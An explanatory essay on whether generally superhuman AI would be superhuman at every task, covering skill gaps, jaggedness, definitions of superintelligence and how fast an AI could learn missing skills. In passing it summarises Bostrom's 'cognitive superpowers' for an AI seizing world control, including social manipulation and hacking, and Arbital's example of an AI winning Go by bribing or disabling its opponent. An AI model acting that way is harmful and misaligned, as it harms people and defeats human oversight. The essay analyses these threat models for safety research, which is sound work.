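# Does superhuman general capability in AI imply superhuman performance on every task?

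## What does it mean for an AI to be superhuman, at one task and in general?

Superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) outperforms people. Chess programs have done so at one game for about twenty years. General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, attempt a far wider range of work, and researchers disagree about whether they will become superhuman at all of it as their abilities grow. Some hold that an AI far above human level in general ability would be superhuman at any task, or could quickly make itself so. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, predicts that systems with human-level generality will lead quickly to AI that surpasses people "in all capacities". Others expect strengths and weaknesses to stay uneven, which Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider probable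 in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind. The disagreement matters for safety because a developer may judge a system harmless if it lacks a skill needed to cause serious harm.

### One task

A task is a piece of work with a standard of success, such as winning a game of chess or translating a contract. A domain is a class of related tasks. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI alignment, grades a machine's performance within a domain on five levels, which Arbital's *Superintelligent* sets out as follows:

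- subhuman: worse than most humans;
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others;
- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time;
- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin;
- optimal: so good that nobody could do better.

Unqualified, "superhuman at a task" means strongly superhuman, that is, better than every human by a clear margin.

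Computer chess went through most of these stages in forty years. According to Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, a program of 1966 could do nothing that a human master could not. The programs of 1986 still lost to masters but found some surprising moves, a home computer of 1991 traded wins with strong amateurs, and by 2006 the machine always won. Arbital tentatively dates a further stage, which it calls "efficient", to about 2016, when human advice stopped improving the machine's play. A program can be strongly superhuman without being efficient, because it may astonish masters and still occasionally make a move that a master can see is wrong. A program can therefore beat everyone on average and still play badly in the positions that suit it least.

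People learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly after a little practice, and two perfect players always draw, so a machine can play the game optimally but never be superhuman at it. No AI could therefore be literally superhuman at every task. Arbital's definition allows for this by requiring a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each domain. Arbital also distinguishes the game on paper from the same game in a real room, where an AI that strongly optimized for winning might sabotage the other player. The rules limit only the moves on the board, so the AI could still distract, bribe or disable its opponent.

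Other tasks also leave little room to outperform people. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, gives the examples of choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking and writing down a phone number. People already get most of the value these tasks offer, though a machine could still do them faster or more cheaply. How far a machine can surpass people at a task therefore depends on how we score it. For example, a computer can't improve on a person's correct answer to a sum, but it can find that answer billions of times faster.

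In an early 2026 essay in Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith suspects that such ceilings are common. He expects AI to overtake the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics, but thinks it may never recommend films much better than a thoughtful person does, because much better recommendations may be impossible. This is a guess, and AI Impacts knew of no careful count of which tasks can be done better than humans do them.

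An AI is no less superhuman in general if it only ties with humans on a task where better performance is impossible. The exceptions of interest are skill gaps, which are tasks or narrow groups of tasks where an otherwise superhuman system only matches good humans or does worse, although better performance is possible.

### Better than which humans?

CheXNet, a 2017 program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, outscored three of the four radiologists in its test. It was also far better than the average adult, who cannot read an X-ray. But it was not superhuman in the strict sense, because the fourth radiologist outscored it.

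Measuring an AI against different groups of people on different tasks can distort the comparison without anyone noticing. Morris and colleagues illustrate their method with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On a mathematics contest, it scored about two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average of human experts, who were strong contest entrants. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored about one standard deviation below the average of ordinary adults. Most ordinary adults would score close to zero in the contest, so measuring both results against them would make the model's mathematics score look much higher and its abilities more uneven.

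Outperforming a single champion is also a different standard from outperforming humanity as a whole. AI Impacts points out that no one person can match everyone else at every task, and that only the whole population, with each task going to whoever does it best, performs at "human level" on all of them. To be superhuman at every task, an AI would have to beat the best person at each one, which no human has come close to doing.

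Outperforming an organised group is harder still. An AI could outperform every individual chemist but not a chemical company, which has division of labour, laboratories and decades of records. Definitions differ on whether such an AI would count as superhuman. Arbital's definition of superintelligence requires estimates at least as good as those of any human or human group.

Whether an AI counts as superhuman also depends on whether the people it is compared with can use tools. Morris and colleagues compare models with unaided people and describe this as a simplification, since in practice both sides have search engines and calculators. In chess, a strong program easily beats any grandmaster who plays alone, but a grandmaster who copies the same program's moves will match it.

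Comparisons between AI and people should also account for cost and time. OpenAI's o3, a model announced in December 2024, scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, but it cost roughly 3,000 dollars per puzzle, while a person could solve one for about five. Whether that counts as human-level performance depends on whether the comparison includes cost.

### General capability and superintelligence

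The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

"Superintelligence" is now the usual word for AI that is superhuman in general, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined it in several slightly different ways. The Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* entry quotes his 1997 definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) instead uses the phrase "every significant cognitive domain", and his 2014 book of the same title uses "virtually all domains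 of interest".

Because Good's definition uses the word "all", a machine that meets it must be superhuman at every intellectual task. Bostrom's qualifiers "practically", "significant" and "virtually" mean that a superintelligence can be ordinary at a few things, provided that those things do not matter much. A machine with a gap that did matter would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

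A system could be superhuman across a domain as a whole and still fail at one task inside it. Arbital rules this out by also requiring that no human be able to find a plan that serves the superintelligence's goals better than the one it chose.

These definitions do not establish that any machine people build will meet them. To test whether a real machine's general capability implies success at every task, we need a measure of general capability that does not already require that success. The natural candidate is how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not specifically trained for. A system can score high on this measure and still do poorly at one of the tasks, because the score combines results from many.

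Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use general capability in much this way. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a sibling who is better than you at two thousand things and worse at one. They argue that it would be silly to insist that the two of you are equally capable. That seems right, and the more capable sibling still has a skill gap.

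*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the same supplement, describes intelligence without relying on a list of tasks, as the ability to predict what will happen and to steer events towards a chosen outcome. On this description, whether great strength at both would carry over to every task is a question of fact.

Some other measures make the argument circular again. Morris and colleagues treat generality as a floor, a baseline of ability above which a system's special strengths rise. If the floor is the system's lowest score, a superhuman floor means superhuman performance on everything in the test. They also report a view opposed to their own, that a sufficiently advanced AI would "by definition" teach itself whatever it lacked. That view includes the disputed ability in the meaning of "sufficiently advanced". Someone would still have to show that a system with excellent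 general scores could teach itself in this way.

### Jaggedness

This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the word to a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, which described a "jagged technological frontier" where AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem no harder. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence", giving the example that the best models could solve complex mathematics problems but get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger.

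Jaggedness is measured relative to human abilities, which are themselves uneven. Humans easily recognise faces but struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers, and this doesn't count as jagged because human ability is the baseline. Morris and colleagues, who propose an index of jaggedness, therefore count a model as smooth if its peaks and valleys match the human ones. For a similar reason, Arbital advises against the phrase "human-level AI", which suggests a humanlike balance of abilities that no machine is likely to have.

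A jagged system therefore need not have any skill gaps. An AI could be a billion times better than people at arithmetic and only modestly better at negotiation, which would make it extremely jagged even though it beats everyone at both. The dispute is about whether an AI's weakest skills fall to the level of good humans or below it.

### The quarrel over the word

By 2025, AI systems were so strong at some tasks and so weak at others that existing terms didn't describe them well. That April, Mollick called o3 and Gemini 2.5 a "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence) (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described them as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they could be relied on.

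People also began to use "superintelligence" more loosely, for systems that excelled only at certain tasks. In response, some writers on AI risk proposed a separate term, "overwhelming superintelligence", for a machine that could outthink humanity as a whole. Others wanted to keep the established meaning, and asked whether the looser one would make Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, a superintelligence. AI Myths, a website critical of claims about AI, makes the same objection with a pocket calculator, which far exceeds any human at arithmetic.

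Smith used a looser definition in the Asia Times essay. Smith argued that AI was "already superintelligent" because it could, for instance, read a whole scientific literature in minutes, but granted that people were still better at some things.

The US government has since broadened the word's meaning further. An executive order of 29 September 2026, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name covers weak systems as well as strong ones. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies were still using the old term.

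So the claim that a superintelligence would be superhuman at every task is true by definition in Good's sense of "superintelligence", false in Smith's, and absurd in the executive order's. "Generally superhuman AI", meaning a system far above human level in general capability, is clumsier but leaves the question open.

### Three claims

Someone who says that a generally superhuman AI could do anything better than people can may mean any of the following:

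1. The system is already superhuman at every task, with the abilities it has now.
2. The system could become superhuman at any task, given a stated amount of time and resources.
3. The system could get any task done at a superhuman level by building specialised tools or calling on existing ones.

Suppose such a system loses its first match at a newly invented card game to a good club player. The loss refutes the claim that the system is already superhuman at everything, but it does not show whether the system would win after a night of practice against copies of itself, or whether it could write a program that wins. To cast doubt on either, one would have to give the system the night of practice or the programming tools and see it fail. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, explains his similar distinction between direct reach, what a system can do now, and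 indirect reach, what it could do after first acquiring further abilities.

A claim about what an AI could learn to do means little unless it specifies how much time and computing power the AI would have. With unlimited amounts of both, a very wide range of systems might learn almost any learnable skill. One AI might need an afternoon to learn a card game, while another might need two years and a new data centre. Both "could" learn the game, but only the first would be ready to play that evening.

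The claim about tools depends on what one counts as part of the system. AI Impacts uses a broad definition, in which superhuman AI is a set of systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. A language model that multiplies badly can get the right answer by calling a calculator, even though the model itself is no better at multiplication. Using the calculator is good enough for most purposes, but not when it is unavailable or when the hard part is noticing that a tool is needed. Since a ten-year-old using a chess program on a phone can also produce superhuman moves, a fair test would have to let the humans use tools too.

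## Why think a generally superhuman AI could master any task it tried?

The main argument for treating an AI's skill gaps as unimportant allows that a generally superhuman system might start out bad at some things, and holds that the system could remove any weakness that got in its way. For one missing skill, the argument has five premises:

1. The system can tell that it lacks the skill.
2. It has a reason to want the skill.
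3. Some method of acquiring the skill exists.
4. The system can find that method and carry it out with the resources it has.
5. The process is fast compared with the events that matter.

So the gap is temporary, and someone who discovers it has learned little about what the system can do.

The parts of this argument come from several writers, chiefly Bostrom and Yudkowsky. For a given skill, the conclusion follows from the five premises. Extending it to "any task" requires all five to hold for every task, so a critic needs to find only one important task where one of them fails.

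Arbital's entry *general intelligence* supports the first two premises with an example. Suppose someone tells a general AI to win a real game of Go against a person. The AI might realise that its opponent would play worse when tired. Working backwards from its goal, it would then discover gaps in its knowledge and have a reason to learn how sleep works, that people wake up to answer the phone, and which internet services can place a call. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could never have done this because it considered only legal moves on the board.

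Working backwards reveals the gaps that block a plan the AI already has. It is less useful for finding gaps that keep the AI from thinking of a plan or noticing that its work is poor. A tone-deaf singer, for example, may practise for years without hearing that they are off-key.

The second premise needs little defence. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to acquire the skills that would help it achieve that goal, and lacking other skills does not hold it back.

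The third premise fails for some tasks, so "any task" is too strong if read literally. Suppose you pick a long random string of characters and publish its hash, a value that anyone can compute from the string but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. You know the string, but if the hash function is secure, no physically possible mind could work it out, however intelligent it is. A defender can restrict the claim to tasks where people succeed through skill rather than private information. Some method of reaching human level must exist for those tasks, because people have used one. It is less certain that there is always a learnable method for beating the best people.

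### Direct and indirect reach

The argument draws on Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach, which he applies to three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is smarter than people by roughly as much as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

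These three forms would be good at different things, which Bostrom describes as a difference in direct reach. A fast mind suits work with many steps that must be done in order, and a collective suits work that its members can divide up. Some problems might be too hard for both. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone.

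However, each could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so all three can indirectly achieve the same things. For example, a collective that can't write like Proust could build a mind with that ability.

Bostrom grants that present-day humanity has the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, provided that people can eventually build one. But humanity's current inability to cure most cancers still seems to be significant evidence about what humanity can do. Indirect reach has no time limit, so Bostrom adds that any of the three forms of superintelligence could create the others faster than people could create the first. The argument depends mostly on this added claim, which is a version of the fifth premise.

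### Six superpowers

Bostrom thinks an AI that is good enough at mathematics, programming and AI research to improve itself can build whatever other abilities it lacks, including empathy and political judgement. He accepts that an early system might be a little like the nerd people tend to picture, brilliant at calculation and oblivious to social life, but he thinks it need not stay that way.

Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. He calls them cognitive superpowers:

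- intelligence amplification: improving its own intelligence through AI research and programming;
- strategising: planning for distant goals and overcoming opponents;
- social manipulation: understanding and persuading people;
- hacking: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems;
- technology research: designing advanced technologies, such as new weapons, and working out how to build them;
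- economic productivity: doing work that earns money.

*Superintelligence 8*, a later guide from the same reading group, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

An AI with one superpower could often use it to get others. Intelligence amplification is the most direct way, but an AI that excelled at strategy and had no talent for research might get human researchers to improve it. Bostrom leaves open whether an AI could have some of the six superpowers for long without gaining the rest. He doubts that an AI that could only design molecular machines would do even that well, because it might have to interpret vague requests, predict how a design would behave outside the simulator, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials. This is a separate reason to expect few gaps, since it suggests that some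 skills can't reach a high level without others.

### Plans that people cannot improve on

Yudkowsky considers the person who predicts that an AI will fail. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent "instrumentally efficient" if people cannot improve on its plans. A superintelligence, as Arbital defines it, must meet this condition. The share prices of large companies have a related property. There is good reason to doubt someone who claims to reliably predict which of them will move by ten per cent next month, because anyone who could foresee such a change would already have traded on it.

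An efficient AI will already have used any remedy that people can think of within five minutes, or had good reason to reject it. For example, a critic might expect an AI's plan to fail because the AI knows nothing about contract law. If the critic can see that the AI could hire a lawyer, an efficient AI can see it too. This reasoning would establish the first premise and the part of the fourth about finding a method.

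Efficiency is a strong assumption, though. An agent efficient in every domain has no blind spots that a person could exploit, and whether a generally superhuman AI would have such blind spots is the matter in dispute. Arbital says that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains. A comment below the entry defending the idea calls efficiency "extremely plausible" given enough raw cognitive power, but concedes that people often assume it when a weaker assumption would do.

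One commenter there tries to prove that a superintelligence would be efficient at all tasks. The proof assumes that an AI will correct any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If people could predict an error, the AI could predict it too and would already have corrected it. The second assumption builds the conclusion into the definition of superintelligence. The proof also works better for estimates than for skills. An AI that knows its forecasts run ten per cent too high can subtract ten per cent, but it could know that its novels are dull without knowing how to write better ones.

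A weaker assumption may be enough for the five premises. The AI would need to notice when it was losing and be competent at looking for a remedy, but it would not need to be beyond human criticism everywhere.

### The human precedent

Much of the argument's appeal comes from what people have done with brains that evolved for other purposes. Humans now operate injection-moulding machines and have walked on the Moon. Our ancestors on the African savannah had neither plastics nor rockets, so evolution did not prepare us for each of these jobs separately.

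*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares people with animals that specialise. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface, but people have flown faster and dived deeper. It adds that a bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, while a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Human brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so one limited set of changes seems to have let humans learn a very wide range of subjects. A machine with more of whatever humans gained might learn subjects that we can't.

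The human precedent is good evidence that one kind of mind can learn many things that nobody designed it for, but weaker evidence that such a mind could become superhuman, or even competent, at everything. People built aircraft and submarines rather than learning to fly like falcons or dive like whales. Similarly, no one has learned to play chess as well as a computer, but people have written programs that do. So the precedent mainly supports the claim that a general intelligence can get a task done with specialised tools, rather than the claim that it can become good at the task itself.

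General ability also fails to close some gaps in human skill. Bostrom mentions people with congenital amusia, who cannot hum or recognise simple tunes although they function normally in most other ways. He concludes that human talents depend on specialised brain circuits as well as on general intelligence. If AI is similar, it may be unable to learn some skills through study and would have to give itself the missing circuit.

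*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions how far we can extend the trend from apes to humans. Brains had already grown a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and us to be like the gap between a man and a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

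### Three routes to a missing skill

The first and most familiar route is to study and practise. The AI learns what good work looks like from textbooks, recordings or an expert. It attempts the task, compares the result with that standard, adjusts and tries again. It must then retain what it has learned, either in notes or in changes to its own network. If all this succeeds, the AI has become good at the task, so this route supports the claim that a generally superhuman AI could become superhuman at anything given enough time and resources.

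Learning from practice depends on feedback. A negotiator who sees only the signed contract never finds out what the other side would have accepted, and could repeat the same mistake for decades.

How much the AI gains from an hour of study depends on how it learns. If Anyone Builds It describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere and would have a head start in designing the streets of another town. An AI that learned like Beth would have less left to learn for each new task.

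An AI can also build a specialist program instead of improving its own abilities. It chooses a measure of success, collects examples or writes a simulator, trains the program, tests it, and uses it when needed. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much a program can achieve when it is designed for one problem. Designers may not have to start from scratch for each problem. A variant of the first algorithm to master Go broke records in chess, and the same algorithm played Atari video games very well. This route supports the claim that the AI could get any task done at a superhuman level, even if it never became good at the task itself. The AI would still have to pose the problem correctly and understand the answer.

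*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that building specialists is the better way to make progress. With limited computing power, a system that uses all of it on proteins should do better at that work than one that also has to fold laundry. Training a model on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. The paper also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning algorithm is best for every problem.

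The theorem has limited relevance here because it averages over all possible problems, and most of those are patternless ones that nobody would want solved. A general AI also doesn't have to beat the best specialist program to be superhuman. An AI that predicted protein shapes less accurately than AlphaFold could still predict them far better than any biologist working unaided.

The remaining route is for the AI to redesign itself or build a successor. It works out what is limiting it, changes the architecture or the training, trains a new version, checks that the new version is better and hands over the work. For example, people program using brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing, and *general intelligence* gives this as one reason they are so bad at it. An AI that could rewrite its own code might add components designed for programming. Redesign could therefore help an AI overcome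 limitations that practice doesn't fix, like those of a person with amusia.

Redesign supports the claim that the AI itself could become superhuman at the task only if the new version counts as the same system. If the new version is a separate successor, the original AI still lacks the skill, and it has a reason to hesitate because the successor might not share its goals. A generally capable AI also might not be good at redesign. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* treats general intelligence and self-improvement as distinct, and says nobody knows whether self-improvement requires general intelligence.

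### Automating AI research

The boldest version of the argument relies almost entirely on redesign. In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI systems first surpass people at coding and then at AI research as a whole. These automated researchers then build an AI that is better than the best humans at every cognitive task. On this view, developers only have to get AI past human level at AI research, because the automated researchers will develop its other abilities, such as diplomacy and law.

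If an AI could use its skill at AI research to fix its other weaknesses, its present weaknesses matter little unless AI research is one of them. But research also takes experiments, computing power and data, and a shortage of any of these could slow it down. Improving an AI's diplomacy, for example, also requires a way to tell good diplomacy from bad. If the AI doing the research lacked that judgement, it would need to get it from somewhere else, perhaps from historical records or human diplomats.

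Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, want the field to replace "artificial general intelligence" as its goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. An AI of this kind can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks that people cannot. The researchers would measure AI by how quickly it learns new skills, because a list of skills to test would never end.

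The proposed measure lets researchers test the fifth premise, though the definition can't show that such an AI is possible. Average learning speed could still mislead them. If an AI learned 999 skills in an hour each and never learned the thousandth, its average over the skills it had learned would be only an hour.

### Is there one thing called intelligence?

James Fodor thinks that Bostrom's case depends on an ambiguity. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), Fodor finds three meanings of "intelligence" in the book:

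- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do;
- a single measurable quantity, rather like IQ;
- skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

Bostrom argues, as Good did, that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI. This treats intelligence as a bundle of separate abilities. But his claim that intelligence grows faster the more of it a system has requires it to be a single quantity. Fodor presents this as a dilemma. If intelligence is a bundle of abilities, an AI would have to improve each one separately and keep them in balance, so there is no reason to expect a sudden rise. If it is a single quantity, a machine could have plenty of it and pass every IQ test, yet be useless at building AI.

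He makes a similar complaint about the six superpowers. An AI that already exceeded people at essentially everything could plausibly gain them all, but one with only a general skill at planning would need much more before it could hold a conversation, do science or manipulate anyone.

A commenter on the essay replies that the single quantity is irrelevant, because an AI could improve several abilities at once. The commenter also suspects that a few features of the mind explain nearly all human reasoning, and cites Tim Ferriss, a self-help writer who used a handful of rules about learning to succeed in several unrelated fields. Another reader suggests that luck and natural talent explain his success instead, since many people try such rules and we hear mostly about those who did well.

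Fodor's objection is stronger against the idea of an intelligence explosion than against the five premises, which don't mention a quantity of intelligence. The premises do require the AI to be good at finding and closing its own gaps, and Fodor is right that a high general score would not guarantee this. Bostrom himself says that if we learned an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might have a bundle of special-purpose tricks for answering test questions and not much else.

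In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that general intelligence is a single quantity. They describe it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There are many goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them, so two equally sensible scoring methods might give the same AI very different scores. They expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious, and warn that such a failure doesn't by itself show a lack of outstanding general intelligence.

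Someone who accepts the five premises can agree with all of this, because it describes what an AI can do at a given moment. An AI with a very unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses might still be good at learning to do the tasks it does badly.

### Many skills, separately built

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on these questions in 2008, thinks of intelligence as an average over many mental abilities. He expects machines eventually to do almost everything better than people. But he expects these abilities to improve through many separate innovations by many organisations, and he doubts that one system could find a single skill that improved them all. On this view, an AI that lacks an ability is a little like a country with no car industry, which could slowly build one or buy cars from abroad.

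Eric Drexler describes a similar world in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his model, AI consists of many services, including one that develops new services, and the range of tasks they cover would widen until it was nearly complete. Drexler therefore accepts something close to the claim that AI could get any task done, but he rejects the assumption that this requires a single agent that improves itself. This matters for the second premise because a gap in the services might then remain until some person wanted it filled, whatever any particular AI wanted.

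Language models are some evidence against the view that each skill needs its own development. They can answer textbook questions about injection moulding, although no engineer set out to teach them that subject. But answering such questions is easier than keeping a factory running, and deep understanding may transfer between subjects less readily than the ability to paraphrase. Measuring how training on one task affects performance on others can help settle this.

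A comment on the LessWrong forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests a position in between. The closest thing to general intelligence might be a part of the mind that acquires skills. It would not be very clever by itself, but it could produce specialised parts for one field after another. The commenter suspects that in people this works only when they can map a new subject onto a way of thinking they already have. If an AI had a similar limit, more practice wouldn't let it master subjects that didn't fit its existing ways of thinking. It would need to redesign itself or build a tool.

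### A species of specialists

The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, and none of them could have made the rocket, the spacesuits and the guidance computer alone. The Moon landings therefore show what a large and varied population can learn over many generations, using writing and schools to pass on knowledge.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* argues that humans 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern people with the internet. If so, culture accounts for most of the difference since then. Another commenter replies that early humans, unlike chimpanzees, had already spread across the planet, which suggests that their individual minds mattered too.

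A single AI could overcome part of this objection by copying itself. Unlike a human child, who has to learn from the beginning, a copy of a program starts with everything the original knew. Bostrom imagines a billion copies pooling their knowledge, so that each one knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. A thousand copies could each learn a different trade. At first, however, they would all have the same blind spots. A person who is stuck can often find someone who thinks differently, but identical copies would first have to train themselves to differ.

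People also learn most skills from someone who already has them. An AI can use the same teachers and books to reach the level of good humans, but to clearly outperform the best humans, it has to go beyond what they know. Chess and Go programs did this by playing against themselves, using the rules to determine who had won. Many other tasks have no rules that determine whether an attempt succeeded.

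Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that human intelligence is general. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess, since a modern program plays far better and is not especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of the problems that exist.

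The fourth premise concerns the resources an AI actually has, so it doesn't follow even if Hassabis and Musk are right about what is possible in principle. A brain that could learn to play like a chess engine after a million years of practice doesn't play chess any better now because of that potential.

### Which premises are questions of fact?

Reasoning about goals is nearly enough to establish the second premise, that an AI would want a skill that helps it. The third premise, that a method of acquiring the skill exists, is safe to assume up to human level for anything people have learned to do. Whether a method exists for going beyond that level is an empirical question, and the only conclusive evidence for a particular task would be a system that had learned to beat the best humans at it.

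The first premise is entirely empirical. Researchers could test it by asking an AI to predict its scores on a mixture of tasks, including some it does badly, and checking whether it predicts low scores on those. To test the fourth premise, they could give the AI an unfamiliar task and a fixed budget, and let it work out how to learn the task without help. An AI that succeeds by studying might still be unable to redesign itself, so researchers would have to test each route separately.

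Timing the same experiment would show how long the AI takes to learn the task, but the fifth premise also depends on how soon the AI needs the skill. That varies with what the AI is trying to do and how quickly other people can respond. A month of training would be fast enough for a plan that takes years, but much too slow for a cyberattack that defenders can stop within hours.

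## How fast could an AI gain a skill it lacks?

A missing skill limits an AI only until the AI acquires it. How long that takes depends mainly on how many attempts the AI needs, how soon it learns the result of each one, and how many attempts it can make at once.

### A simple model of practice time

Suppose an AI needs N attempts to learn a skill, and has to wait a time t before it knows how an attempt went. K copies of the AI practise at once and share everything they learn. The practice then takes about

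N × t / K

If a skill takes 10,000 attempts of one hour each, one copy of an AI working nonstop needs nearly fourteen months, and 100 copies need about four days.

Adding copies eventually stops helping, because some attempts can't begin until the results of earlier ones are in. Call a batch of attempts that can run side by side a round, and let R be the number of rounds that must follow one another. However many copies there are, the practice can't take less than

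R × t

If the same skill needs 50 successive rounds, it takes at least 50 hours. Two hundred copies (10,000 divided by 50) are enough to reach that limit, and adding more doesn't shorten the time.

The model leaves out the time the AI spends thinking and retraining between rounds. It also assumes that there is enough hardware for all the copies and that the AI finds out how each attempt went. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* uses research on human experts to show how much depends on this feedback. In some professions, experienced people are not much better than novices because they get too little of it. The psychologist James Shanteau found good performance among weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges, and poor performance among parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. A weather forecaster soon learns whether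 it rained, but an intelligence analyst may never learn whether a judgement was right, so for much of an analyst's work t is infinite and practice doesn't improve skill.

### Go and chess

Self-play in board games is the classic case of fast learning. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*). It played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none.

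The program spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, it takes about 80 seconds, and 4.9 million games played one after another would take more than twelve years. To fit them into three days, DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once.

The minimum time is harder to work out, because nobody knows how many rounds were necessary. The training produced 700 new versions of the network. If each version had to learn from at least one complete game by the version before it, the training must have taken at least about 16 hours.

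AlphaZero, the more general program that followed, learned chess even faster. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported 44 million games in nine hours, generated on 5,000 specialised chips. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after four hours. At 40 milliseconds a move and 100 moves a game, t, the time per game, is four seconds, and the formula gives about 5,400 games at once, or roughly one per chip. The close match is partly luck, since 100 moves a game is a guess.

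Both programs became superhuman quickly because a game takes seconds, the rules determine the winner, and a computer can run thousands of games in parallel. People had already chosen the game, supplied the rules and designed the learning algorithm. Opponents later found weaknesses that self-play had left in programs of this kind.

### When results take months

An AI could be slow to gain a skill if the results of each attempt arrive slowly. If it needs 20 rounds of practice, one after another, to learn how best to grow a crop that ripens in three months, the practice takes five years. Running a million copies would allow 20 million attempts in that time instead of 20, but the copies would not finish any sooner.

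This conclusion depends on the rounds having to happen one after another. Suppose there are about a million possible growing schedules, and each season's trial rules out half of those that remain. With one trial at a time, finding the best schedule takes 20 seasons, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. With a million fields, the AI could try every schedule at once and finish in one three-month season. It would still need 20 seasons if each harvest changed the soil and the next trial had to start from the changed soil. For most skills, nobody knows how many rounds are unavoidable, and R is the most uncertain number in the model.

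*Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay from the GPT-4 era, describes a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein working on one project. It predicts that they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

One way to shorten the wait is to use a simulator, which might replace a three-month season with a minute of computing, so that 20 rounds take 20 minutes. But the simulator has to be right about whatever decides success. In Go, the rules are a perfect simulator. For a crop, someone must first have measured how the plants respond to water, soil and pests, and the AI needs at least one real season to check that its simulated success carries over. If the check fails, it has to correct the simulator and wait another season. Three such checks take nine months, which is still much less than the five years needed for 20 real seasons.

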